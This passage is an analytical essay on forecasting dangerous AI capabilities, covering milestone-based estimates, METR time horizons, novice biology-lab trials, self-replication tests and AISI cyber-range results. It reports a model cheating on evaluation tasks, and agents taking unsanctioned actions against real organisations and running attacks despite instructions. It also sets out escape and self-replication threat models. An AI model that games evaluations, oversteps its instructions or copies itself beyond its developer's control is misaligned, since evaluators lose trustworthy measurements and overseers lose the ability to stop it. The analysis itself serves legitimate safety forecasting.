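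The method can also produce a very low estimate when every run fails. Phuong and colleagues tested two early Gemini models on "Implement paper", a task with four milestones. Both models failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone, and the reported upper bound on their chance of completing the task was below 1 in 2,700. Forty failures on the complete task would have given an upper bound of about 9%. Most of the difference comes from assuming that the agent has to pass all four milestones and that the four probabilities can be multiplied.

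Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, give a hypothetical example in which multiplying the success rates for two milestones underestimates how often an agent passes both. A hidden factor, such as a suitable software setup, is present in 10% of attack campaigns, and the agent passes both milestones when it is present and neither when it is absent. Testing each milestone separately would show a 10% success rate for each. Multiplying those rates gives 1%, but the agent passes both milestones in 10% of campaigns.

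They also used the forty failures to calculate how many attempts at individual milestones the agent could make before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the number is at least 169. If the agent keeps each milestone it has passed, the number is only ten, because it needs to pass each milestone only once. Both figures assume that the agent does no better in real use than it did from the prepared starting points, which the test cannot check.

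Højmark and colleagues compared milestone estimates with actual success rates on ten multi-step tasks, most of them from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. Agents built on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 attempted each complete task and each milestone 100 times. When an agent had to submit every intermediate answer in the prescribed order, the actual rate fell outside the 97.5% interval on only one task. When only the final answer counted, the actual rate fell outside the interval on seven tasks, and the estimates were consistently too low.

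The estimates were too low because the formula counts only the route through the milestones, and agents found other ways to the answer. They could, for example, do steps in a different order. Højmark and colleagues had chosen tasks with a natural sequence, so they expected a larger error on open-ended work such as debugging a large program. Their 100 complete runs also cannot check estimates far below 1%, the rates that matter most.

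A forecaster could tolerate an error that stayed the same from model to model, because the trend would still be right. But more capable agents will probably find more routes the evaluators didn't think of, so the estimates would fall further below the truth as the danger grew.

### Counting an expert's help

If an agent never passes some milestone, Phuong and colleagues measure how much help it needs, with a method called expert best-of-N. At each step, the software samples N possible next actions and sorts them from most to least probable according to the model. A human expert picks the first one that seems to make progress. If that is number i on the list, it counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help, which is 1 bit for the first action, 2.6 for the second and 3.6 for the third. Converting the bits back into probabilities over k steps gives

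success rate ≈ 1/(i₁(i₁ + 1)) × 1/(i₂(i₂ + 1)) × … × 1/(iₖ(iₖ + 1))

Each factor is at most one half, even when almost any action would work, so an agent that needed no real help with a ten-step task would get an estimated success rate of 1 in 1,024. Højmark and colleagues found that the estimates correlated little with actual success rates and always underestimated them, by more than the milestone estimates did.

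They traced the error to the weights. Statisticians often study rare events by making them more common and then weighting the results to correct for this. The right weight for each step is the action's probability in normal use divided by its probability when the expert chooses. The formula uses only the action's position on the list, which can be very different from that ratio.

The number of bits can fall gradually from one model to the next while both models score zero, but a forecaster would need a reliable way to convert that number into a success rate.

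### From a thousand prompts to a hundred thousand

A developer may test a model on a thousand prompts and then release it to people who send millions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the model's behavior at the larger scale from the smaller test. They estimated each prompt's "elicitation probability", the chance that it produces a harmful answer. A prompt that the model refuses 9,999 times out of 10,000 looks safe in an ordinary test, but its elicitation probability is above zero.

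Most of the risk comes from the few worst prompts, so Jones and colleagues extrapolated the upper tail of the distribution. They converted each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores:

log(share of prompts that score above ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative because fewer prompts reach higher scores. Extreme value theory, the statistics of extreme events such as record floods, gives reasons to expect a straight line in the tail. If the line continues, −log p for the worst of n prompts falls as a power law in n.

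In the following example, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts reduces −log p by a third. The evaluator measured the first two rows and forecast the rest.

| Number of prompts | Chance that the worst prompt produces a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |

An evaluator who sampled one answer to each of the first 1,000 prompts would almost certainly see nothing harmful, but the elicitation probabilities are enough to show that the risk is rising.

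Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using models from Anthropic's Claude family. They used tests with 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the risk from the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time across all settings, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard distribution to all the scores.

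The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, though, so even these errors were small in absolute terms.

These experiments mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate in a single pass. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a telling keyword. The forecasts had an average error of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and in 75% of cases they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would work more than half the time. But a keyword is weak evidence that the instructions would be useful.

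The method assumes that users send the same kinds of prompts as the evaluators did. Real attackers adapt to the model, and Jones and colleagues did not test that. They also did not extrapolate by more than a factor of 1,000. The forecast covers increased use of a single model, so on its own it does not predict the risk from a stronger successor.

Using this method on agents would bring back the original difficulty, because evaluators would have to estimate each elicitation probability from repeated complete runs. If an agent succeeded once in 10,000 runs, they would need thousands of runs for every prompt. Jones and colleagues suggest saving effort by abandoning prompts unlikely to be among the worst.

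### METR's time horizon

METR's approach avoids having to measure rare successes by using tasks of very different lengths. A model that always fails at day-long tasks may succeed at some that take an hour, and its successor may complete slightly longer ones. As long as the collection includes tasks near the limit of what each model can do, scores will change gradually from one model to the next.

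Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take skilled people between one second and 30 hours. They ran each agent about eight times per task. Some tasks had graded scores, which they converted into passes and failures by using typical human performance as the pass mark. They then fitted a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results of each agent:

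P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon and β determines how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

The 50% horizon sounds more impressive than it is for most uses. Horizons at an 80% success rate were four to six times shorter than at 50%. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes, so a fivefold gap would put its 80% horizon at 22 minutes. Kwa and colleagues did not have enough data to measure the 95% horizon confidently.

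Low success rates also matter to someone worried about attacks, and at those rates the answer depends heavily on the shape of the curve. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers an alternative in which an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute the task would take a human. This is the continuous version of a constant error rate per step. The table compares the two curves for a model with a 50% horizon of 110 minutes.

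| Success rate | Task length on a logistic curve with a fivefold gap | Task length with a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 80% | 22 minutes | 35 minutes |
| 50% | 110 minutes | 110 minutes |
| 5% | 56 hours | 8 hours |

The logistic curve and the constant-failure-rate curve predict a 5% success rate at task lengths that differ by a factor of seven. Kwa and colleagues measured a larger gap between the 50% and 80% horizons than a constant failure rate implies. This is evidence against a constant failure rate, but it doesn't establish that the logistic curve is right at 5%.

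People also misread what the horizon measures. In METR (2026), one of the original study's main authors wrote that the horizon is not how long an AI can work independently, and that many readers overstate its precision. How long a task takes depends on who does it. On a small set of METR's own software tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the horizon for relying on contrived tasks and a small, biased sample of people.

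Kwa and colleagues had more confidence in the trend than in any single horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise every model's result. This partly reassures forecasters, but predicting when agents will manage a particular attack requires knowing the level as well as the trend. If the estimated length of the attack were wrong by a factor of 5 to 18, the error would equal about two to four doublings. At one doubling every seven months, that would move the forecast by 16 to 29 months.

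### Running out of long tasks

The longest tasks have always been the weak point of METR's horizon estimates. According to *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post, only 14 of METR's tasks took between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at about 60% of tasks that took one to two hours, but its estimated horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed every task between two and four hours, which pulled the whole curve down. The post also notes that the topics of these tasks are public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on similar ones, perhaps without intending to.

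METR later expanded the collection to 228 tasks, but by 2026 it was becoming too easy for the best models. When a model passes nearly every task, there are too few failures to locate its curve precisely. Ten failures in ten runs cause the same problem at the other extreme. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, follows METR's rule of excluding models with horizons above 16 hours from the trend. Analysis choices also matter more for these models. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, horizons fell by up to 20% for recent models and by less for older ones.

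An OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed how wide the uncertainty had become. The model sometimes cheated on its tasks, and METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

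METR did not consider any of these figures robust. A run in which the model cheats doesn't show whether it can do the task. Discarding those runs left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

Forecasters may also lack a figure when they need one. On its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that because of limited capacity it may measure a model some time after its release, or not at all.

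Evaluators could keep the graded scores instead of converting them into passes and failures. A review by METR (2026) describes a family of measures that compare how an agent's score and a person's score rise as each spends more money, tokens or time on the same task. The review generally doesn't recommend one measure over another, and it doesn't address how hard these score curves are to measure in practice.

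### Is a longer task a harder task?

METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes a human, so going from 3 minutes to 30 should add as much difficulty as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. When they replaced the straight line with a flexible curve, the curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that longer tasks in that range were hardly any harder for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore added much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

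Their method also predicted results on unseen tasks better than the standard one by all 12 measures they used. The improvement came largely from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. Some of the corrected horizons for these models fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves were almost the same.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. They calculated each system's general ability on the tasks without converting it into human time, and the rescaled results matched METR's horizons almost perfectly. So METR's graph may be a good record of progress on these tasks even where its label in minutes is misleading. Forecasters can rely on it more to judge whether models are improving steadily than to judge which tasks models can do.

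They also found that an agent's repeated runs on the same task all had the same result 83% of the time. If every run were an independent draw at the rate the standard curve predicts, the figure would be about 60%. An agent with a two-hour horizon, meaning a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks, therefore tends to succeed consistently on some of those tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. So evaluators learn more from adding tasks than from repeating the ones they have.

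There could be another flat stretch among tasks longer than any METR has collected. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the roughly straight relationship should continue there. If difficulty levelled off again beyond 30 hours, a modest improvement in ability could move a model from tasks that take people days to tasks that take weeks, and forecasters could not predict this from the present data.

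## Do real harms turn on a single success?

A single attempt to break into a network or make a dangerous substance either succeeds or fails, but defenders rarely face just one attempt. Attackers can try again, recover from mistakes, do some of the work by hand or choose a more valuable target. These options affect how much harm results from a given success rate, more for some kinds of harm than for others.

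### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

An attacker whose tool fails 99 times out of 100 will probably succeed within 100 attempts. Success rates that look negligible in a test can therefore matter a great deal.

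Repeated attempts against a single target make the danger arrive earlier but no more gradually. Suppose a new model raises the success rate of each attempt from 0.1% to 4%. An attacker who tries 100 times against the same network goes from a 10% chance of getting in to a 98% chance. If the attacker instead tries once against each of 100 networks, the expected number of break-ins rises from 0.1 to 4, in proportion to the success rate. The harm increases gradually in the second case because it adds up across victims.

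The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. An average rate of 1% could mean that every network is vulnerable 1% of the time, or that one network in 50 is vulnerable half the time and the rest never are. If an attacker made a hundred attempts against a randomly chosen network, the chance of at least one success would be 63% in the first case and 2% in the second. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) studies this effect with mathematics problems and prompts that ask for harmful content. The chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts on any one problem, but the average over many problems shrinks much more slowly, as a power law, because some problems have extremely low success rates.

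People who need one success and people who need consistent success can also rank the same models differently. In *Bank-World* (2026), AI agents attempted each of 25 banking tasks eight times. Sol and Grok each succeeded at least once on 20 tasks, but Sol succeeded all eight times on eight of them and Grok on only one. A bank would much prefer Sol. If the models showed the same pattern of results on attacks, a criminal who could make eight attempts would find them equally useful, so a forecaster who tracked only reliability would underestimate the danger from Grok.

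### Recovery from failed steps

A model that can recover from mistakes gets repeated tries within a single attempt. In the 30-step attack, a model that fails each step 20% of the time completes the attack about once in 800 attempts. If it can retry each failed step once, the error rate per step falls to 4% and it completes the attack 29% of the time. With two retries per step, it succeeds 79% of the time. A forecaster who assumed that every mistake was final would predict that this attack becomes practical several model generations later than it actually does.

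Those figures overstate the attacker's chances, because they assume that the model notices each failure and that each retry is independent of the last. A model that lacks a skill will usually fail again. Nguyen and Fithian found that an agent's repeated runs on a task usually had the same result, which suggests that many retries would be wasted. Some mistakes also alert the defender, who may block further attempts.

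### People who supply the missing steps

Most tests of autonomous agents require the model to do everything itself, but a criminal can do the steps the model often fails. In the earlier example, the model held back by one hard step completes the 30-step attack 7.5% of the time on its own. If a person can reliably do that step, the rate rises to about 75% with the same model. Testers who measured only complete autonomous attacks would miss this danger, but scoring each step separately would show which skill the person had to supply.

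Adding a person to a model does not always improve the results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared beginners who could use language models with beginners who had only the internet, on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but the models alone often did better than the people using them. Testing a model alone can therefore underestimate a team in which the person supplies a missing skill, and overestimate one in which the person has to recognise and use good advice.

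### How much damage a success causes

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates risk from four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Suppose 50 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected damage is $10 million a year. This damage is proportional to the success rate, so it doubles when the rate doubles and doesn't jump when the rate reaches 50%.

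According to the paper, AI could increase this total by making attempts more likely to succeed, by letting attackers make more of them, or by letting attackers reach larger and better-defended victims. In the example, a tool that allowed ten times as many attempts would add as much expected damage as one that raised the success rate from 1% to 10%. A test of the success rate would detect only the second tool. The paper relies on expert judgement to estimate how model abilities affect these factors, so its structure is more dependable than its totals.

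### Cyberattacks

Software can repeat a cyberattack at little cost, and many organisations run similar systems, so ordinary cybercrime can cause serious harm even with a success rate of 1% or less. The 50% threshold common in time-horizon measurements is therefore much too high for identifying when serious harm becomes possible.

Detection limits how often attackers can retry. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 10% chance of exposing the attacker, which ends the campaign. The attacker then has about a 9% chance of succeeding before being caught. If a better model doubles the chance of success per attempt to 2%, the overall chance rises to about 17%. Detection reduces the risk, but the risk still grows steadily as the model improves. An attacker caught by one company may also be able to start again elsewhere.

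The harm from most cybercrime does not depend on a single success. An attack on one critical system, such as the controls of a power grid, comes closer, because the operators care whether anyone gets in at all. Cybercrime therefore supports the view that smooth measures can give usable warning. The best measure is the success rate over many complete attacks, supplemented by scores for individual steps while complete successes are still too rare to measure. Log-likelihood is much less directly related to the damage.

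### Synthesis and the laboratory trial

Retries are slower in a laboratory. If an attempt takes two weeks and succeeds 1% of the time, a year of continuous work gives a 23% chance of success. Even with good written instructions, someone also has to handle the materials, notice when an experiment has gone wrong and work out why.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a summer 2025 trial of how much AI helped with the physical work. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, without instructions or a teacher. They randomly assigned 76 to have internet access only and 77 to have internet access plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The tasks represented skills needed to build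 a virus from its genetic sequence but used materials that posed little danger. Scientists judged the results without knowing which group each participant was in.

The main test was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group did so, compared with five in the internet group. Active Site's summary of its trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, also gives the success rates for individual tasks.

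| Task | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring liquids accurately | 82% | 78% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks. They estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. (Active Site's summary gives 16 of 17.)

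The main test alone does not show that AI was useless to these beginners, nor do the results for the steps show that it helped almost everywhere.

So few people completed the core tasks that chance could easily have determined which group did better. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. At the success rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The 95% interval for the ratio between the groups ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the main test is good evidence against a threefold improvement but cannot rule out a twofold one.

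The 21 leads are also weaker evidence than they seem because they are not independent. People had to finish early steps before reaching later ones, so a group that started well would tend to stay ahead. When Hong and colleagues analysed progress through each task as a whole, they estimated an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped, depending on the task. This suggests that the models helped people get started and get further, but it does not show that more people would finish. In DNA assembly, the AI group was ahead at every step except the last.

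Multiplying the separate success rates doesn't reproduce the main result either. For the three core tasks, the product is about 2.0% with AI and 1.2% without, which is too low for both groups and wrongly puts the AI group ahead. One reason is that participants could attempt virus production only after succeeding with the cells, so the product counts success with the cells twice. Another is that the same capable people probably succeeded at several tasks.

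The trial suggests that mid-2025 models probably gave beginners modest help under these conditions but did not transform what they could do. Real conditions could be easier or harder. In a post published by METR (2026), one of the trial's authors noted that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, and that outsiders might take months to build tools that make a model more useful. But the team supplied the equipment and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to combine them into a complete project.

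Tests on a computer, such as the one by Zhang and colleagues, would have given a very different impression. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) states that beginners using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of an internet-only group of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. It also describes internal laboratory studies in which people who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such relationship for growing cells. AISI had not yet published its laboratory studies in full, so it is hard to say why the results differ.

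Experts also expected too much. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the trial's results. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The virologists, who knew most about the work, were the least accurate.

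The forecasters expected the danger to rise gradually as more beginners succeeded. Parry and colleagues asked them for the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3% if 5% of beginners with AI could complete the core tasks, 0.7% if 25% could, and 1.3% if half could. The forecasters had just overestimated the effect of AI, but their answers still give a reason to care about laboratory success rates well before most beginners succeed.

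For synthesis, those who think only task success matters are right to discount tests that end with a written answer, since people did much better on those than in the laboratory. Progress through the physical steps is a more useful proxy. It does not show that anyone can complete the route, but it could justify preparing safeguards and repeating the trial with newer models. Waiting for a clear result on the main test would be risky because such trials are slow. According to METR, setting up this trial took a team of four more than a year, and developers released four new leading models while it was running.

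### Escape and self-replication

An AI system that copied itself onto computers outside its developer's control, and kept running there, might be impossible to shut down. In that case the first success could matter more than all later ones. Developers also run many copies of a model at once, so the number of attempts could be very large. If each run had a one in a million chance of escape and a developer made 10,000 runs a day, the chance of at least one escape would be about 1% per day and 97% over a year. Evaluators would need about three million runs without an escape to rule out such a low rate by testing alone.

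However, copies of the same model are not fully independent. If one copy lacks the necessary skill, the others probably do too, so 10,000 runs may provide far fewer than 10,000 separate chances. But different copies receive different tasks and may find different weaknesses. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber test in July 2026 in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not have to escape a closed environment. Still, behaviour that occurs in 8% of runs is almost certain to appear at least once in a test of that size. The rate can also change quickly between models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports an AISI simulation in which complete unsanctioned attacks occurred in 0%, 6.3% and 29.2% of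 runs for three successive models.

An escape requires ability as well as an attempt. AISI measures that ability with RepliBench, which tests the component skills of self-replication, including obtaining the model's weights (the files that contain its parameters), acquiring computing power, installing a copy and keeping it running. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model from early 2023 had a success rate below 5%, and by summer 2025 two models had exceeded 60%.

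These results show rapid progress on the components, but not that a model could replicate itself. The models did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install a copy and maintain access. As with the attack that had one hard step, the average can be good even if most attempts would fail at one stage. The tests also simplify each task, and a real system would have to complete them all in sequence without anyone noticing.

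The tests are more informative when models fail. AISI argues that a model that cannot perform every component probably cannot replicate itself, at least by the route the tests assume, but that a model that can perform them all might still fail to replicate. Low component scores can therefore support a claim that a model is safe for now. As scores rise, that claim weakens, and evaluators need to test the complete sequence.

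Anthropic ran tests of that kind in 2026 on poorly secured household devices, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could carry out many of the steps but struggled to complete them all in sequence. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the sequence, though only in simplified tests that left out some security measures. Anthropic estimated that the small models would be able to replicate on their own by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate.

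Harm from escape depends more on a single success than harm from ordinary cybercrime does, which favours the view that task success is what matters for risk. The damage from an escape would still vary. Anthropic expects escaped systems to spread slowly and to depend on insecure devices, so defenders could limit the harm by securing those devices beforehand. They can use rising component scores to decide when to start, whereas a developer that waited for a complete escape in testing might see its first one outside the test.

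## How much warning smooth trends gave in 2025 and 2026

AISI has run a test that closely resembles the imaginary 30-step attack. It built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an AI agent has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI counts the steps each agent completes, so the results show what a forecaster could have learned while every agent was still failing.

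### Half the steps, then three complete attacks

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps in an attack and never completed all of them. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that it first gave only to selected partners. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack. The Decoder later reported similar results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, reports them for a newer version of Mythos Preview.

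| Model | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 22 | 2 of 10 (3 of 10 in AISI's May post) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | not given | 6 of 10 |

Suppose that a forecaster in February knew only that Opus 4.6 completed half the steps. Someone who took this as a 50% chance of success at each step would calculate a one in four billion chance of completing all 32, and would conclude that the danger was remote. But an agent that fails early may never get to try the later steps. If it fails at each step with the same probability ε and stops at its first failure, then

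average steps completed = (1 − ε) × (1 − (1 − ε)^32) / ε

Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps then implies an error rate of 4.7% per step and a 22% chance of completing the attack, or about two successes in ten attempts. It had none, which would happen about 9% of the time if the true chance were 22%. Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps implies an error rate of 2.4% per step and a 46% chance of success, which is compatible with its three successes in ten attempts.

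The second forecaster would have warned slightly too early, and the first would not have warned at all. Both used the same score, so the second forecaster's warning came from knowing how the steps depended on one another.

A few hard steps may also have held the models back, as in the earlier example of an attack with one unreliable step. Mythos Preview's three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its seven failed runs averaged about 18, not far above Opus 4.6's average of 16. Most of the rise in the average therefore came from the complete attacks. A forecaster would have learned more from each earlier model's best run than from its average, because a run that reaches step 30 shows that the model can get past every earlier step.

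AISI's shorter challenges gave an earlier sign. No model could complete the expert-level ones before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them. But these scores were a poor guide to how much the leading models would differ on long attacks. Mythos Preview scored over 85% on an easier group of challenges, which UC Today described as broadly comparable to the scores of Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives expert-level scores of 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4. A moderate advantage on separate tasks can become a large one when an agent has to link dozens of them.

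A second simulated network, Cooling Tower, shows why evaluators need to know where an agent failed. It focuses on industrial control systems, and the first version of Mythos Preview could not complete it. AISI noted that the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial controls. About a month later, the newer version completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts.

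Anyone who waited for a complete attack on The Last Ones saw one in April. They could have had about two months' warning from Opus 4.6's step counts, and up to a year's from the first successes on expert-level tasks. Before AISI published its Mythos Preview results, it had already reported rapid progress on realistic attacks and worked with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on advice about using AI in defence, as its *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes.

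The complete runs were themselves only a warning of real harm, because the agents started with access to a weakly defended network, nobody tried to stop them, and they faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

### Two doubling times, both too slow

AISI also tracks a time horizon for cyber tasks at an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, measured since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

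By a rough calculation, a forecast made in September 2025 could have been more than a year late. AISI put the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that month, at 16 minutes. Reaching eight hours from there takes almost five doublings. If each doubling took eight months, models would have reached eight hours at the end of 2028, and if each took 4.7 months, in August 2027. Yet in spring 2026 Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more, on every attempt. Other models may have been ahead of Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, but even if the best horizon then was twice as long, the faster forecast would still have been about a year late.

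AISI had checked how much its estimate depended on any one model by leaving out each in turn, which gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This narrow range reflects only uncertainty about the past trend, not the chance that the next model will depart from it, which was the bigger risk. AISI warned that its curve was not a prediction.

The revision of the estimated doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 was a better clue. Three months of new results had nearly halved the estimate, which gave forecasters good reason to allow for another acceleration. Someone planning in February could have used 4.7 months as the central estimate and also prepared for a doubling time of two or three months.

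It's still unclear how abruptly cyber ability improved. AISI calculated that METR's results for software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4 months with it, so the model barely changed that trend. Cyber skills may have improved faster than software skills in general. But AISI could not measure the two new models' time horizons precisely, because it had only six long tasks, had timed few people on them, and both models solved nearly all of them. In May, AISI did not know whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. By December, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), it saw no evidence that the acceleration in cyber abilities would slow.

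### What a six-dollar budget leaves out

To keep results comparable over time, AISI limited each agent to 2.5 million tokens per task when measuring its time horizon. That is a very small budget for an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens, costing $168, to break into a harder network. At the same price per token, 2.5 million tokens would cost about $6.

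The token limit makes the trend easier to follow but understates what models can do. Without it, the latest models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon. On The Last Ones, where agents could use up to 100 million tokens, their performance was still improving at that maximum. Newer models also gained more from extra tokens than older ones did, so the gap between the capped score and an attacker's real results probably grew.

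Suppose a larger budget makes a model's horizon four times as long, which is two doublings. At 4.7 months per doubling, a forecast based on the score from the smaller budget would put the date when the horizon reaches a given length more than nine months too late. A forecaster can measure the speed of progress with the smaller budget, but needs separate tests with a realistic budget to measure the current horizon.

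The surrounding software matters too, as Barnett and Thiergart's example of GPT-4 Turbo showed. In a related case, the model behind Mythos Preview changed while the product name stayed the same. The newer version succeeded in six of ten runs, up from three in ten, but ten runs are too few to rule out chance. But it also completed Cooling Tower for the first time. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change estimates of what the best models can do, so a forecaster who updates only when a developer launches a new model will miss some progress.

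### Severity levels and working exploits

Anthropic's own tests of Mythos Preview provide a second record of partial and complete success. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-level severity scale, from a basic crash (level 1) to complete control over what a program does next (level 5). Each model made one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 entry points into widely used open-source software.

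| Result | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2 | about 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Level 3 | 1 | a handful at levels 3 and 4 combined |
| Level 4 | 0 | |
| Level 5 | 0 | 10 |

Less serious crashes slightly more than doubled, while complete successes went from zero to ten. A model that fails all 7,000 attempts could still have a true success rate of up to 0.04%, or about three successes per 7,000 attempts. The true success rate therefore probably rose at least threefold, and it could have risen much more. A forecaster counting the milder crashes would have seen that models were finding more flaws, but not how soon they would turn one into a complete takeover.

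The two older models also had nearly identical scores, so a forecaster in March had no trend to extrapolate. The single crash at level 3 in each case was a faint sign that the models had begun to move up the scale.

A test on the Firefox browser gave a clearer warning. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the test with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. Ten attempts with Opus 4.6 would probably have produced none, but the larger test showed that it could occasionally succeed. An attacker able to make hundreds of attempts could already have used that ability.

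Anthropic had this information and still did not foresee the size of the change. A month before the announcement, it wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. That described the model accurately, but it would have badly misled a defender who took it as guidance for the rest of the year.

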